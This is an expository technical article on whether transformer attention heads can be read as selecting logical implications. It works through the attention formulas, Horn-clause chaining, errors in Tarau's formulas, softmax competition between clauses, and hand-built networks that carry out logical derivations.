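# Reading transformer attention as implication selection: logical and proof-graph interpretations and their limits

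## What an attention head computes and what counts as a proof step

A transformer is the type of neural network used in nearly all current large language models. It takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), holds a vector of numbers for each token, and uses these vectors to predict the next token. Attention heads are the only parts that move information between positions in the sequence. A head compares a vector computed at the current position, the query, with a vector computed at each position available to it, the key. It then returns a weighted average of a third set of vectors, the values, giving the most weight to positions whose keys best match the query.

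Some authors read this operation as a step of logic. Tarau (2026), in *Modeling Next-Token Prediction as Left-Nested Intuitionistic Implication*, suggests treating each key and value as an if-then statement, with the query selecting the statements that apply. Whether that description is right depends on what a head computes and what logicians require of a proof step. A head does arithmetic with weights that training has adjusted to improve predictions, while a proof step is either allowed by a rule or invalid.

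### From query to output

The formula dates from the paper that introduced the transformer, as a system for machine translation: Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. Write $x_i$ for the vector at position $i$. The head multiplies it by three matrices of trained weights to get a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

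The dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ measures how well the query at position $i$ matches the key at position $j$. A function called softmax exponentiates these scores and divides each by their total, which gives the attention weights:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})} \qquad (j \le i)$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a query or key. Every weight is greater than 0, and the weights at one position sum to 1. The head mixes the values in these proportions and multiplies the result by a fourth matrix:

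$$r_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j, \qquad h_i = W_O r_i$$

The condition $j \le i$ is the causal mask. Position $i$ can attend only to itself and earlier positions, because a model in training could otherwise copy the next token instead of predicting it. The program sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity, so their exponentials are 0. The original transformer, a translation system, used the mask only in the half that produced the output sentence. Most language models today consist of that half alone, and *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey of such models, assumes the masked version throughout.

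Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from growing with the dimension $d_k$ of the queries and keys. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so its typical size grows as $\sqrt{d_k}$. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push softmax into a region where its gradients nearly vanish and training stalls.

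For example, suppose a head at the third position of a text has $d_k = 4$, and its query has dot products of 4, 0 and 2 with the three visible keys. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k} = 2$ gives scores of 2, 0 and 1. Their exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 2.72, which normalize to weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. If the three values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the head returns the mixture (0.91, 0.33), which equals none of them. If the dot products were ten times larger, the first weight would exceed 0.9999 and the head would return almost exactly the first value. Theorists often study the limit of this process, called hard attention, in which the highest-scoring position gets all the weight, or tied positions share it equally.

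### The residual stream and the feed-forward blocks

A layer contains several heads. Vaswani and colleagues ran eight side by side, each with queries, keys and values of 64 entries, in a model whose main vectors had 512. They described the layer's output as the eight results laid end to end and multiplied by one large matrix. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, an Anthropic study of very small transformers, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out that the same output is a sum. The large matrix can be cut into eight blocks, one for each head to use as its $W_O$, so that each head independently adds a vector to a running total.

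That running total is the residual stream. At each position it starts as the embedding, a trained vector for the token found there, and every later component adds to it. (Information about word order also has to enter somewhere, either in the embeddings or in the queries and keys, because the attention formula by itself ignores order.) Leaving out some rescaling, one layer does this:

$$y_i = x_i + \sum_{\text{heads}} h_i, \qquad x_i' = y_i + \mathrm{FFN}(y_i)$$

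After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the stream at each position into one score per vocabulary token, and a softmax converts these scores into predicted probabilities. The stream performs no computation itself. Elhage and colleagues call it a communication channel because any later component can use what an earlier one adds, even many layers further on. Researchers still start from this picture. For example, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) treats heads and feed-forward blocks as the nodes of a graph, linked by the stream.

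FFN stands for the feed-forward block (also called an MLP), which takes one position's vector at a time and moves nothing between positions. In the 2017 design it multiplies the vector by a matrix to get 2,048 numbers, replaces the negative ones with 0, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to 512:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = W_2 \max(0, W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

These blocks hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's weights, according to Elhage and colleagues. They analysed models without the blocks, partly because they had made little progress in understanding what the blocks compute. They also left out layer normalisation, the rescaling that the formula for a layer omits. Real models include both, and often further variations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defends the simplified form on the ground that it shows how many components contribute additively to a shared stream.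 But leaving out the blocks is a serious omission for a logical reading, because even an exact account of the heads alone covers a minority of the weights.

### Where a head attends and what it writes

Queries, keys and values are intermediate quantities, and substituting their definitions into the formulas removes them. The score before scaling becomes $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j$, and the head's output becomes

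$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} \, W_O W_V x_j$$

Two matrix products describe the whole head. Elhage and colleagues call $W_Q^\top W_K$ and the computation around it the query-key circuit, which determines where the head attends. The product $W_O W_V$ belongs to the output-value circuit, which determines what an attended position contributes to the stream. The query affects how much of position $j$'s contribution reaches position $i$, but not what that contribution is.

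They illustrate the separation with a thought experiment in which the model runs twice. All the selecting happens in the first run, which records the attention weights. The second run keeps those weights fixed, so its output is a linear function of the input tokens, provided the model has no feed-forward blocks and layer normalisation is ignored.

In a model whose only layer is an attention layer, both circuits reduce to tables over the vocabulary. One table lists how strongly each token attends to each possible earlier token. The other lists how much each attended token raises or lowers the score of every possible next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, so a person can look up any entry but can't read the whole table. Deeper models are even harder to interpret because the input to heads in later layers already contains the output of other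 heads.

The two circuits also differ in how easily researchers can interpret them. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) calls the query-key circuit legible because anyone can plot the attention weights, and the output-value circuit opaque because nothing ties the individual entries of a value vector to anything a person could name. Elhage and colleagues are more cautious about the plots, which show where a head attended but not whether an earlier head supplied the information that made those keys match.

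### Implications, rules and chaining

In logic, the basic unit is the proposition, a statement that is true or false. The implication A → B, "if A then B", is false only when A is true and B is false. Modus ponens is the step from A and A → B to B. Logicians also call it implication elimination, a name that goes back to a system Gerhard Gentzen published in 1935. Wadler explains in *Propositions as Types* that Gentzen gave each logical connective one kind of rule for introducing it and another for using it. For implication, the first rule lets us conclude A → B once we have derived B by assuming A, and the second is modus ponens.

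Rules often need more than one premise. A Horn clause is a rule with a single conclusion and any number of premises, such as A and B → C. (Strictly, Horn clauses also include clauses with no conclusion, and those with exactly one are called definite clauses.) Section *5.3 Propositional Definite Clauses* of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence* sets out the theory. A clause with no premises is a fact, and a knowledge base is a set of facts and rules. Modus ponens extends to rules with several premises, so once every premise has been derived, the conclusion may be derived too. The language is deliberately limited so that a program can derive everything that follows from a knowledge base in time proportional to its size. It cannot express "A or B", or that something is false.

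Suppose A is a fact and the rules are A → B and B → C. Forward chaining starts from known facts. It derives B from A using A → B, then C from B using B → C, and stops because no rule adds anything new. Backward chaining starts from a goal, say C. It uses B → C to reduce C to the subgoal B, then A → B to reduce B to A, and stops because A is a fact. Both procedures use the same two rules, but in opposite orders. Forward chaining selects rules whose premises are already known, while backward chaining selects rules whose conclusion matches the current goal.

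One of the textbook's examples, with the letters changed, shows why finding a matching rule is not yet a proof. The facts are S and T, and the rules are:

- Q and R → P
- S and T → Q
- V and T → Q
- P and V → U
- T → R

Forward chaining derives R, then Q, then P, and stops without reaching U or V. Backward chaining from P needs Q and R, and two rules conclude Q. If the procedure picks "V and T → Q", it must prove V, which is not a fact and which no rule concludes. The attempt fails even though the rule's conclusion matches the goal, and the procedure has to go back and try the other rule.

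### What makes a derivation a proof

Each step of a proof must be an instance of a stated rule. A proof cannot conclude A from B and A → B, however often A is true when B is, because no rule has that form. The premises of each step must also be established already, either as facts or as conclusions of earlier steps. For example, B → C cannot be used to derive C until B has been established. A procedure is sound if it meets both conditions and its rules never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. Everything it derives is then true whenever the knowledge base is true. If A is false, a conclusion C derived from it may also be false, but the derivation is still correct because it shows only that C follows from the knowledge base.

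The remaining condition concerns what happens when the knowledge base grows. Add the fact D to the example, or the rule D → E, or a hundred more of either, and the derivation of C stands exactly as before. Logicians call this property monotonicity. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic*, where Cn(Γ) is the set of everything that follows from the premises Γ,

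$$\text{if } \varphi \in Cn(\Gamma), \text{ then } \varphi \in Cn(\Gamma \cup \Gamma')$$

Classical logic and the logic of definite clauses are monotonic, but everyday reasoning mostly is not. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety flies, and takes it back on hearing that Tweety is a penguin. Poole and Mackworth show, in *5.7 Complete Knowledge Assumption*, that definite clauses lose monotonicity if we add rules of the form "conclude D unless E can be derived", because a new fact E then removes D. Such non-monotonic systems also have exact rules, so a head that failed monotonicity could still be performing a recognised kind of logical inference, though not applying modus ponens to definite clauses.

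Implication can also be treated as a function. Under the Curry–Howard correspondence, a proof of A → B is a procedure that turns any proof of A into a proof of B, and modus ponens applies that procedure to a proof of A. Haskell Curry noticed the link between implications and the types of functions in 1934. William Howard extended it to the other connectives in a manuscript that circulated from 1969 and appeared in print in 1980, as Wadler recounts. In the running example, let $a$ be a proof of A, $f$ a proof of A → B and $g$ a proof of B → C; then $g(f(a))$ is a proof of C. A head's output-value circuit is also a function, but that alone does not make it a proof of an implication, because $W_O W_V$ will multiply any vector of the right length, whereas $f$ accepts only proofs of A.

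### Four questions for a logical reading

An attention head operates on vectors, not statements, so an author who reads a key as a premise must say which statement that key expresses. The arithmetic of attention allows more than one choice. Tarau places the condition in the key and the consequence in the value. The main construction in Phan and Yamamoto's *Implementing Derivations of Definite Logic Programs with Self-Attention Networks* (2024) does the reverse, with a rule's conclusion as the key and its premises as the value, so that the network can chain backward.

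An author who says that a head "contains" an implication could mean one of two things. The implication could be in the prompt, where each position supplies a key and a value, and the pair reads as "if this key is matched, this value follows". This is an implication instance, and it lasts only as long as the text that produced it. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it, are an example from trained models. The implication could also be in the head's trained weights, whose two circuits can link one kind of token to another in every prompt. This kind of conditional pattern is a weight rule. Implication instances and weight rules need separate evidence.

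An implication is applicable in modus ponens when its premise is established, and in an attention head when the dot product is high relative to the other scores at that position. Because softmax depends on differences between scores, a head whose keys all match badly still assigns weights that sum to 1. Backward chaining can fail, as it did at V, but the attention formula has no outcome that corresponds to failure. A head can only approximate failure, for instance by attending to a position whose value is close to zero.

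Attention weights can be fractions, but modus ponens does not draw partial conclusions. For this reason, Phan and Yamamoto, whose logic has only two truth values, replace softmax with hard attention. Tarau keeps the fractions and describes a weighted proof graph, which still needs a rule for how the weights affect the conclusions. The weights could be probabilities, strengths of evidence, or only the proportions of a mixture. A large weight also does not always mean a large contribution. Elhage and colleagues found that heads often attend to some default token when nothing in the text matches, and that the value vectors there are small. They therefore plotted each weight multiplied by the length of its value vector, which can show that a position with nearly all of a head's attention contributes almost nothing.

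## The proposal: a query selects among implications

The idea that attention applies implications comes from the closing discussion of a paper that Tarau posted in January 2026. A transformer can usually continue a prompt with misspellings or missing words, while a program that applies rules only on an exact match would get stuck. Tarau takes this as a sign that transformers match rules approximately, and suggests that they do so in attention.

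### Clauses in memory

One formula in the proposal is about words. It treats attention as a family of rules of the form (E → w_before) → w_after, where E is a context extracted from the text so far, w_before is a word the text has reached, and w_after is the word to predict. The model gets E → w_before from what it has read and the rule as a whole from training. One modus ponens then gives the prediction:

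$$\frac{E \to w_{\text{before}} \qquad (E \to w_{\text{before}}) \to w_{\text{after}}}{w_{\text{after}}}$$

Another formula describes the parts of a head. Memory is a set of clauses $k_i \to v_i$, one for each key, and the head computes something like $(q \to k_i) \to v_i$. Tarau writes a double arrow here, with the same meaning. If the query establishes the key, at least approximately, then the value follows. Softmax stands in for the choice of which clauses to apply. If a head picked one clause, a small change in its trained weights would usually leave the pick unchanged, and training would have no gradient to follow. Softmax is differentiable, so small changes in the scores produce small changes in the output.

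For example, suppose a prompt contains the sentences "Anna lives in Rome", "Anton plays the cello" and "Clara lives in Lima", and then asks about Anna. Suppose also that earlier layers have gathered each sentence into a single position, with the name in the key and the rest in the value. The clauses are then Anna → Rome, Anton → cello and Clara → Lima. The query is Anna, so the head should return mostly Rome.

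The discussion ends with a research programme in which keys index reusable clauses, queries determine the degree to which each clause applies, values represent the facts that follow, and several heads correspond to interacting proof steps that run in parallel. The programme also treats the attention matrix as a proof graph and feed-forward blocks as chains of implications between hidden features.

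The programme doesn't separate implication instances from weight rules. Anna → Rome is an instance, while the rules about words are weight rules, because Tarau describes their links as learned. Calling the clauses behind the keys "reusable" fits weight rules much better than it fits anything a prompt supplies.

### A sketch attached to a different model

The paper offers no experiment on attention. Its subject is a model without any.

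The Arrow Language Model is a recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and keeps a single vector $h_t$ as its record of everything so far. Each token changes that vector by the update $h_{t+1} = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_t + U((V^\top h_t) \odot s_t))$, where all tokens share the matrices $U$ and $V$, each token has its own vector $s_t$, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Tarau reads each update as one modus ponens. Order matters because applying "the" and then "cat" generally gives a different vector from applying them in the reverse order. The logical counterpart is a left-nested chain such as (the → cat) → sits, which does not imply (cat → the) → sits. The model is mathematically closest to the multiplicative recurrent network that Sutskever, Martens and Hinton introduced in 2011. Tarau deliberately overfits the model to nine texts, including *War and Peace* and *Ulysses*, and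 then uses it to rank stored sentences that contain a query. He reports training times of four to nine minutes per text and query times of 0.1 to 0.3 seconds, but no accuracy figures and no comparison with a transformer.

The August 2026 version of the paper still names a logical account of transformers as a central open challenge but leaves out the formulas for attention, so the formulas are a suggestion. The Arrow model would work just as well or badly if they were all wrong, so it gives no reason to accept or reject them.

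### Testing the formulas

The formulas can still be checked as logic. Tarau works in the implication-only part of intuitionistic logic, which is stricter than ordinary logic because a proof has to construct what it proves. Everything provable there is also valid in ordinary logic, so a formula has no proof if even one assignment of true and false to its variables makes it false. We read a → b → c as a → (b → c). The axiom p → (q → p), known as K, lets us put any assumption in front of a statement we already have.

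How does the clause k → v compare with the nested formula (q → k) → v? Suppose first that q is established.

- From k → v to (q → k) → v: assume q → k. Together with q this gives k, and k → v then gives v.
- From (q → k) → v to k → v: assume k. By K, q → k follows, and the nested formula then gives v.

Given q, the plain clause k → v and the nested formula (q → k) → v imply each other. Without q, the nested formula still implies the plain clause, but the converse can fail. For example, if q, k and v are all false, then k → v is true, but (q → k) → v is false because q → k is true and v is false.

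A head always has a query, so it seems reasonable to treat q as established. The nesting then adds nothing, and the head can be described more simply. The query supplies q, the match supplies q → k, and the memory supplies k → v, so two applications of modus ponens give v. Without that assumption, the nested formula would make every value in memory follow whenever the query is false, because in ordinary logic a false statement implies everything, including every key.

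A similar mistake is to count the keys as facts too, because every visible position has a key just as every head has a query. If the keys were facts, k → v would give us every value without the query, and there would be nothing left to select. So the key in Anton's clause has to mean something like "the question is about Anton", which is false here, rather than "the text mentions Anton", which is true.

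The formula about words has this problem. By the derivation above, (E → w_before) → w_after implies w_before → w_after, which no longer depends on the context E. Tarau includes this theorem (in other letters) in a list of useful ones, and takes it to show how a small local cue can trigger the next word once a rich context is in place, but the derivation doesn't require that context. Let E be "this text is about rivers", w_before "bank" and w_after "erosion". Once the word "bank" has appeared, K gives E → bank whether or not E is true, so "erosion" follows even in a text about mortgages. A rule that depends on its context needs both premises, as in the Horn clause E and w_before → w_after.

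Two further formulas in the paper need repair. For next-token prediction, Tarau writes $I_p$ for the chain that represents the words so far and $I_f$ for the full chain $I_p \to w$, and gives the inference as

$$I_f \to (I_p \to I_f) \to w$$

This is not valid. Take "the cat" as the prefix and "sits" as $w$, and let "the" be true and the other two words false. Then $I_p$, which is the → cat, is false. That makes $I_f$ true and $I_p \to I_f$ true, yet $w$ is false. The trouble is that $I_p \to I_f$ already follows from $I_f$ by K, so it adds no information, and no premise asserts the prefix itself. The modus ponens that the text describes is

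$$I_f \to I_p \to w$$

which is valid. The paper's own worked example has this form, and its theorem prover accepts it, so the printed formula looks like a slip.

Tarau writes feed-forward blocks as $p_1 \to p_2 \to \cdots \to p_n \to \text{out}$, intending a pipeline from one feature to the next. Under the bracket convention, however, this formula is a single rule with $n$ joint premises whose order doesn't matter, as Tarau notes about such chains earlier in the paper. A pipeline would need separate implications, $p_1 \to p_2$, $p_2 \to p_3$ and so on. Tarau does call this part schematic.

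These errors don't invalidate the basic idea, which needs only q, q → k and k → v. They do show that the nested notation suits attention poorly, although it works well for the left-nested chains of the Arrow model.

### Applicable clauses compete

The bigger difficulty is softmax. Suppose that, after division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, the query about Anna scores 4 against Anna's clause, 1 against Anton's (the names are a little alike) and 0 against Clara's. The weights are then about 0.94 for Rome, 0.05 for cello and 0.02 for Lima, which looks like rule selection with a little noise.

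If "Anton plays the cello" is changed to "Anna plays the cello", two clauses apply, the scores are 4, 4 and 0, and the weights are about 0.50, 0.50 and 0.01. Forward chaining would derive both facts about Anna without either weakening the other, but the head returns half of each. The weight on Rome drops from 0.94 to 0.50, although neither that clause nor its match with the query has changed.

| Clause | Score | Softmax weight | Score after the change | Softmax weight | Does logic derive it after the change? |
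|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | 4 | 0.94 | 4 | 0.50 | yes |
| Cello | 1 | 0.05 | 4 | 0.50 | yes |
| Lima | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.01 | no |

In logic, every applicable clause yields its conclusion, but softmax divides a fixed total weight among the applicable clauses, so each extra one reduces the weight on the others. This does no harm when the clauses have the same conclusion, because their weights add up. If two sentences both said that Anna lives in Rome, the head would return Rome with a combined weight of 0.99. Dividing the weight does harm when the clauses have different conclusions that are all true.

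A later layer with a fixed threshold does not reliably undo this. Suppose the values point in separate directions and a feed-forward block accepts any conclusion with a weight above 0.1. With nine clauses at score 4 and one at 0, each of the nine gets 0.11 and passes. With ten at score 4 and one at 0, each of the ten gets just under 0.1 and none passes. Lowering the threshold lets more of these conclusions through, but it also lets through more conclusions from clauses that don't apply. The weights sum to 1 even when no clause applies, so three clauses that all score 0 get 0.33 each, and all three already pass at a threshold of 0.1.

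Softmax is arguably closer to production systems, an older kind of rule-based program, than to logical deduction. Each rule in a production system pairs a condition with an action, and when several conditions hold at once, the program needs a policy for choosing which rule to run, such as running the most specific one. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) describes a production system whose rules are simple enough to implement exactly in a type of transformer and, in the simplest case, apply in a fixed sequence. When one rule matches much better than the others, softmax behaves like a policy of running the best match. When two rules tie, a production system would still run one in full, whereas the attention head runs both at half strength.

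The competition comes from dividing by the total, which sigmoid attention doesn't do. It computes each weight separately as $\sigma(s + b)$, where $s$ is the score, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$. *Better Models, Faster Training* (Sadashivaiah, Dasoulas et al., 2026) uses it in models of gene activity, where several regulators can control one gene at once and a head may need to attend strongly to all of them. The paper sets $b = -\log n$ for a sequence of $n$ tokens. With this setting and three clauses, Anna's home gets a weight of 0.95 both before and after the change to the cello sentence, while the cello's weight rises from 0.48 to 0.95.

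That is closer to logic, but it still doesn't match it. Clara's clause gets a weight of 0.25 even though it doesn't apply. And because $b$ depends on the length of the sequence, a score of 4 gives a weight of 0.95 among three tokens but only 0.15 among 300. A fixed $b$, which the method also allows, would remove the dependence on length.

The sigmoid version has practical advantages. Sadashivaiah and colleagues measured lower loss with it on all six of their held-out datasets, and *Sigmoid Self-Attention is Better than Softmax Self-Attention* (2025) argues theoretically that it needs less data to reach the same error. Neither result concerns logic, but sigmoid attention would be a starting point for anyone who wanted a transformer whose heads fire every applicable clause.

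### Earlier systems that match rules by similarity

Soft rule matching predates the attempt to find it in attention. In *End-to-End Differentiable Proving*, published the same year the transformer was introduced, Rocktäschel and Riedel (2017) built a backward-chaining prover that matches symbols by comparing vectors. An ordinary logic program can't use a rule about "grandfatherOf" to answer a question about "grandpaOf", because the symbols differ. Their prover gives every symbol a trained vector and scores a pair of symbols by $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the distance between the two vectors. Symbols with the same vector score 1, and symbols far apart score close to 0. Each proof gets the score of its weakest match, and each goal gets the score of its best proof.

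The prover matches rules softly without making them compete, so if two rules each match a goal at 0.95, both keep that score. Adding a rule can raise a goal's score but never lower it, because the score comes from the best proof and the earlier proofs are still available. In that respect, the prover is more faithful to logic than softmax attention is.

The prover also had to try every rule on every goal, which made large knowledge bases impractical. It was hard to train because, as *Neural Theorem Provers Do Not Learn Rules Without Exploration* (2019) explains, each step adjusts only the two vectors in the worst match of the best proof. Rocktäschel and Riedel did recover readable rules, such as that a place located in a subregion is also located in the region around it. But on its own, their prover mostly did worse than ComplEx, a model that guesses missing facts without using rules. It beat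 ComplEx on three of four knowledge bases, but only after the two were trained jointly.

Softmax entered this line of work partly to save computation and parameters. *Differentiable Reasoning on Large Knowledge Bases and Natural Language* (2019) used it to build the predicates of learned rules as weighted mixtures of known predicates. The nearest forerunner of a query that selects implications came a year later, from Minervini, Riedel and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reasoning Strategies in End-to-End Differentiable Proving*. In one version of their prover, a memory holds $n$ rules, and the vector $x$ for the goal's predicate determines how much attention each rule gets:

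$$\alpha = \mathrm{softmax}(Wx), \qquad f_i(x) = \alpha M_i$$

Row $j$ of the matrix $M_i$ is the vector for the $i$-th predicate of rule $j$, so the output is a new rule, and the prover then establishes its premises. Minervini and colleagues compare this to a network that looks up values by their keys. They trained their provers on puzzles about relationships in small family graphs, tested them on larger graphs, and reported the best results at the time.

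Unlike an attention head in a language model, this system is built to use rules. Its designers know which vectors stand for premises and which for conclusions, and they can decode a learned rule by finding the known predicates nearest to its vectors. But it has the same weakness as an attention head when rules tie. If two stored rules each get half the attention, every predicate in the resulting rule is the midpoint of two others and may not closely match any predicate in the knowledge base.

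Replacing an exact match with a similarity score can cause inconsistencies even without softmax. Maene and De Raedt (2023), in *Soft-Unification in Deep Probabilistic Logic*, proved that the 2017 prover can give different scores to the same question under two logically equivalent programs. In their example, one program has the rule that X equals X for every item in the list a, b, c. The other lists the facts that a equals a, b equals b and c equals c. Suppose that a and b have similarity 0.25, while c has similarity 0.5 to each of them. For the question of whether a equals b, the first program gives 0.25. The second gives 0.5, because it can match the question to "c equals c", whose weaker match is 0.5. Maene and De Raedt avoid the discrepancy by treating similarities as probabilities. *Embeddings as Probabilistic Equivalence in Logic Programs* traces further side effects to similarity not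 being transitive, and instead assigns probabilities to whole systems of equivalences between symbols.

The dot product in an attention head isn't transitive. The vector (1, 0) has a dot product of 1 with (1, 1), which has a dot product of 1 with (0, 1), but (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a dot product of 0. With implications, A → B and B → C always give A → C. The dot product is also symmetric, while A → B and B → A are different statements. So even in the modest version of the proposal, where a high score stands for q → k, the score is a measure of fit that training has made useful, not a degree of implication in any strict sense.

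Attention still has a role in systems that learn explicit rules. *ANDRE* (2026) uses it to compute "and" and "or" on truth values between 0 and 1. For "and", the attention scores are highest for the smallest truth value among a rule's premises, so the weighted average comes close to the minimum. For "or", a similar step approximates the maximum over the rules. Competition suits these operations because the minimum or maximum of a set of numbers depends on only one of them.

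## Constructions in which attention carries out logical inference

Tarau offered formulas but no transformer that uses them. Other authors have built networks to perform logical inference, setting the keys, values and thresholds by hand so that each layer carries out a known inference step. Such a construction proves that attention can carry out the step under stated conditions, but it gives no evidence about trained models, whose weights are learned.

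### A derivation in four layers

The simplest construction is Phan and Yamamoto's. Their example program has seven clauses, each written with its conclusion first, so p ← q ∧ r means "p holds if q and r both hold". The symbols ⊤ and ⊥ stand for true and false, which makes t and u facts and w unprovable.

- p ← q ∧ r
- q ← s
- r ← s ∧ t
- s ← u
- t ← ⊤
- u ← ⊤
- w ← ⊥

Each clause has one key and one value, both vectors with nine entries, one for each of p, q, r, s, t, u, w, ⊤ and ⊥. The key has a 1 at the clause's conclusion, and the value has a 1 at each premise. For p ← q ∧ r, the key is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and the value is (0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Two extra key-value pairs map ⊤ to ⊤ and ⊥ to ⊥, so a subgoal that has reached either one stays there.

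The query is the current goal, with a 1 for each symbol still to prove. Its dot product with a key is 1 if the clause's conclusion is in the goal and 0 otherwise. Hard attention divides the weight equally among the clauses that score 1, and the output is a mixture of their premises. The feed-forward block then replaces every positive entry with 1, and the result is the query for the next layer. Starting from p, the network runs like this:

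| Layer | Goal | Attention weights on clauses | Output of attention | Next goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p | p: 1 | q: 1, r: 1 | q ∧ r |
| 2 | q ∧ r | q: ½, r: ½ | s: 1, t: ½ | s ∧ t |
| 3 | s ∧ t | s: ½, t: ½ | u: ½, ⊤: ½ | u ∧ ⊤ |
| 4 | u ∧ ⊤ | u: ½, ⊤: ½ | ⊤: 1 | ⊤ |

In layer 2, s gets twice the weight of t because both matching clauses have s as a premise. The threshold removes this difference, since a goal only lists what remains to be proved. The derivation succeeds when only ⊤ remains. The derivation takes four layers because the longest chain from p to a fact has four clauses. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) argues that forward chaining likewise needs more layers as chains get longer.

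Without the clause w ← ⊥, the network can treat w as proved when it isn't. Suppose we delete the clause and start from the goal p ∧ w. Only the clause for p scores 1, so it gets all the weight, and w disappears from the goal. The network then reaches ⊤ without having proved w. To prevent this, Phan and Yamamoto give every unprovable symbol a clause that leads to ⊥, and count a derivation as failed once ⊥ appears.

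They prove that one layer performs one step of backward chaining for every program that meets their conditions. They also believe this shows that large language models have an implicit power of logical inference, a claim that goes well beyond the proof. Their network receives the same keys and values at every layer, whereas a transformer recomputes them from the residual stream. It also has no residual connection, so each goal replaces the last one. Gradient descent could not train the network as it stands, because hard attention and the threshold are both step functions.

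### Removing the conditions

Phan and Yamamoto allow only one clause for each conclusion, because attention would otherwise merge clauses that share a conclusion. In a program with p ← q and p ← r, the two keys are identical, so each clause gets half the weight and the output is half q and half r. After the threshold, the goal becomes q ∧ r, although proving either q or r should be enough to prove p.

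The textbook example from the first section violates this condition, because both "S and T → Q" and "V and T → Q" conclude Q. Starting from P, the network reaches Q ∧ R and then S ∧ T ∧ V. Since V is unprovable, the next goal contains ⊥ and the derivation fails, although P follows from the facts. The network cannot go back and try the rules for Q separately, because it has merged their premises and keeps no record of which premise came from which rule.

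A network that requires the premises of every matching clause will miss some conclusions, but it won't derive a false one. It also loses monotonicity, because adding a rule can remove a conclusion. If p ← ⊤ is the only clause for p, the network proves p in one layer. Adding p ← w changes the goal to ⊤ ∧ w, which fails at the next layer.

Softmax causes worse trouble. With the goal p, the clause for p scores 1 and the other eight keys score 0, so softmax gives weights of 0.25 and 0.09. (Phan and Yamamoto leave out the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, which would bring the weights even closer together.) The output is then:

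- ⊤: 0.28
- q and r: 0.25 each
- s and ⊥: 0.19 each
- t and u: 0.09 each

A threshold at zero switches on all seven symbols that appear as premises in any clause. Because ⊥ is one of them, the derivation fails at the first layer for every goal. Raising the threshold doesn't help here. Three of the nine values contain ⊤, and their small weights add up to more than the weight on q or r, so any threshold that excludes ⊤ also excludes q and r.

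If we multiply every score by 10, the eight irrelevant keys together get less than 0.0004 of the weight, and a threshold of 0.05 reproduces the whole derivation. But that threshold works only for short goals. If a goal has 25 symbols whose clauses share no premises, each premise gets a weight of 0.04, so the network discards all of them.

*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022) gives a forward-chaining construction that keeps softmax and also handles rules that share a conclusion. Each rule has a vector that holds its premises, its conclusion and a truth value for each. In the attention step, each premise attends to rules whose conclusion is the same symbol and receives the truth value stored there. The feed-forward layers then compute the truth value of each rule's conclusion from those of its premises.

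For a constant β, the attention score is at most 3β/4 for a different symbol, at least β for the same symbol, and 5β/4 for the same symbol already marked true. Suppose again that p ← q and p ← r, and that only q is true. Any premise p elsewhere in the program attends to the copy of p that the first rule has made true, and the copy that remains false makes almost no difference. Competition between keys therefore computes "or" here, although it ruins the mixture in the backward network. The theoretical guarantee requires β to exceed 300 ln 10, or about 691, and at such scores softmax attention is so sharp that it behaves like hard attention.

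### Which way the implication points

Phan and Yamamoto use conclusions as keys and Tarau uses premises, but both use the same attention formula. A key for p paired with a value for q can mean "to prove p, prove q" or "p is known, so q is known". The four-layer table above, with the same numbers, also correctly shows forward chaining from the fact p in a program with every arrow reversed (p → q ∧ r, q → s, and so on).

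The choice of direction does change what counts as an error. When two pairs share the key p and have the values q and r, the network returns both values. This is wrong for backward chaining, where one would suffice, but right for forward chaining, because p → q and p → r together establish both. The residual connection also suits forward chaining better, because it keeps p after the network uses it, and a fact stays true. In a backward-chaining network, p would stay on the list of goals until some component subtracted it.

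Phan and Yamamoto also build a forward-chaining network by exchanging the roles of keys and values. The key for p ← q ∧ r has ½ at q and ½ at r, and the value has a 1 at p. The query lists the symbols known to be true. Each fact has a key that matches the fact itself, so it stays true from step to step. Starting from t and u, the first step gives s the value 1 and r the value ½. The second gives q and r the value 1 and p the value ¼, and the third gives p the value 1. A symbol counts as true only if its value is exactly 1. Because no value exceeds 1, an average reaches 1 only if every value in it is 1, so a partly satisfied rule does not make its conclusion true.

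Softmax cannot produce these results, because s, t and u must all have the value 1 after the first step and softmax weights sum to 1. Phan and Yamamoto therefore use the raw scores as weights, which reduces the layer to a matrix multiplication. Each conclusion can still have only one clause. The backward version needed this condition to avoid missing valid conclusions, but this version needs it to avoid deriving invalid ones. For example, with p ← a ∧ b and p ← c ∧ d, and only a and c true, each clause contributes ½, so p reaches 1 although neither clause applies.

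Other work confirms that the attention formula does not fix the direction of inference. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) shows that a one-layer transformer can find paths in a tree in both directions. To go backward, a single head starts at the goal node and repeatedly puts most of its weight on the parent of the current node. To output the path from root to goal, the model works in two stages.

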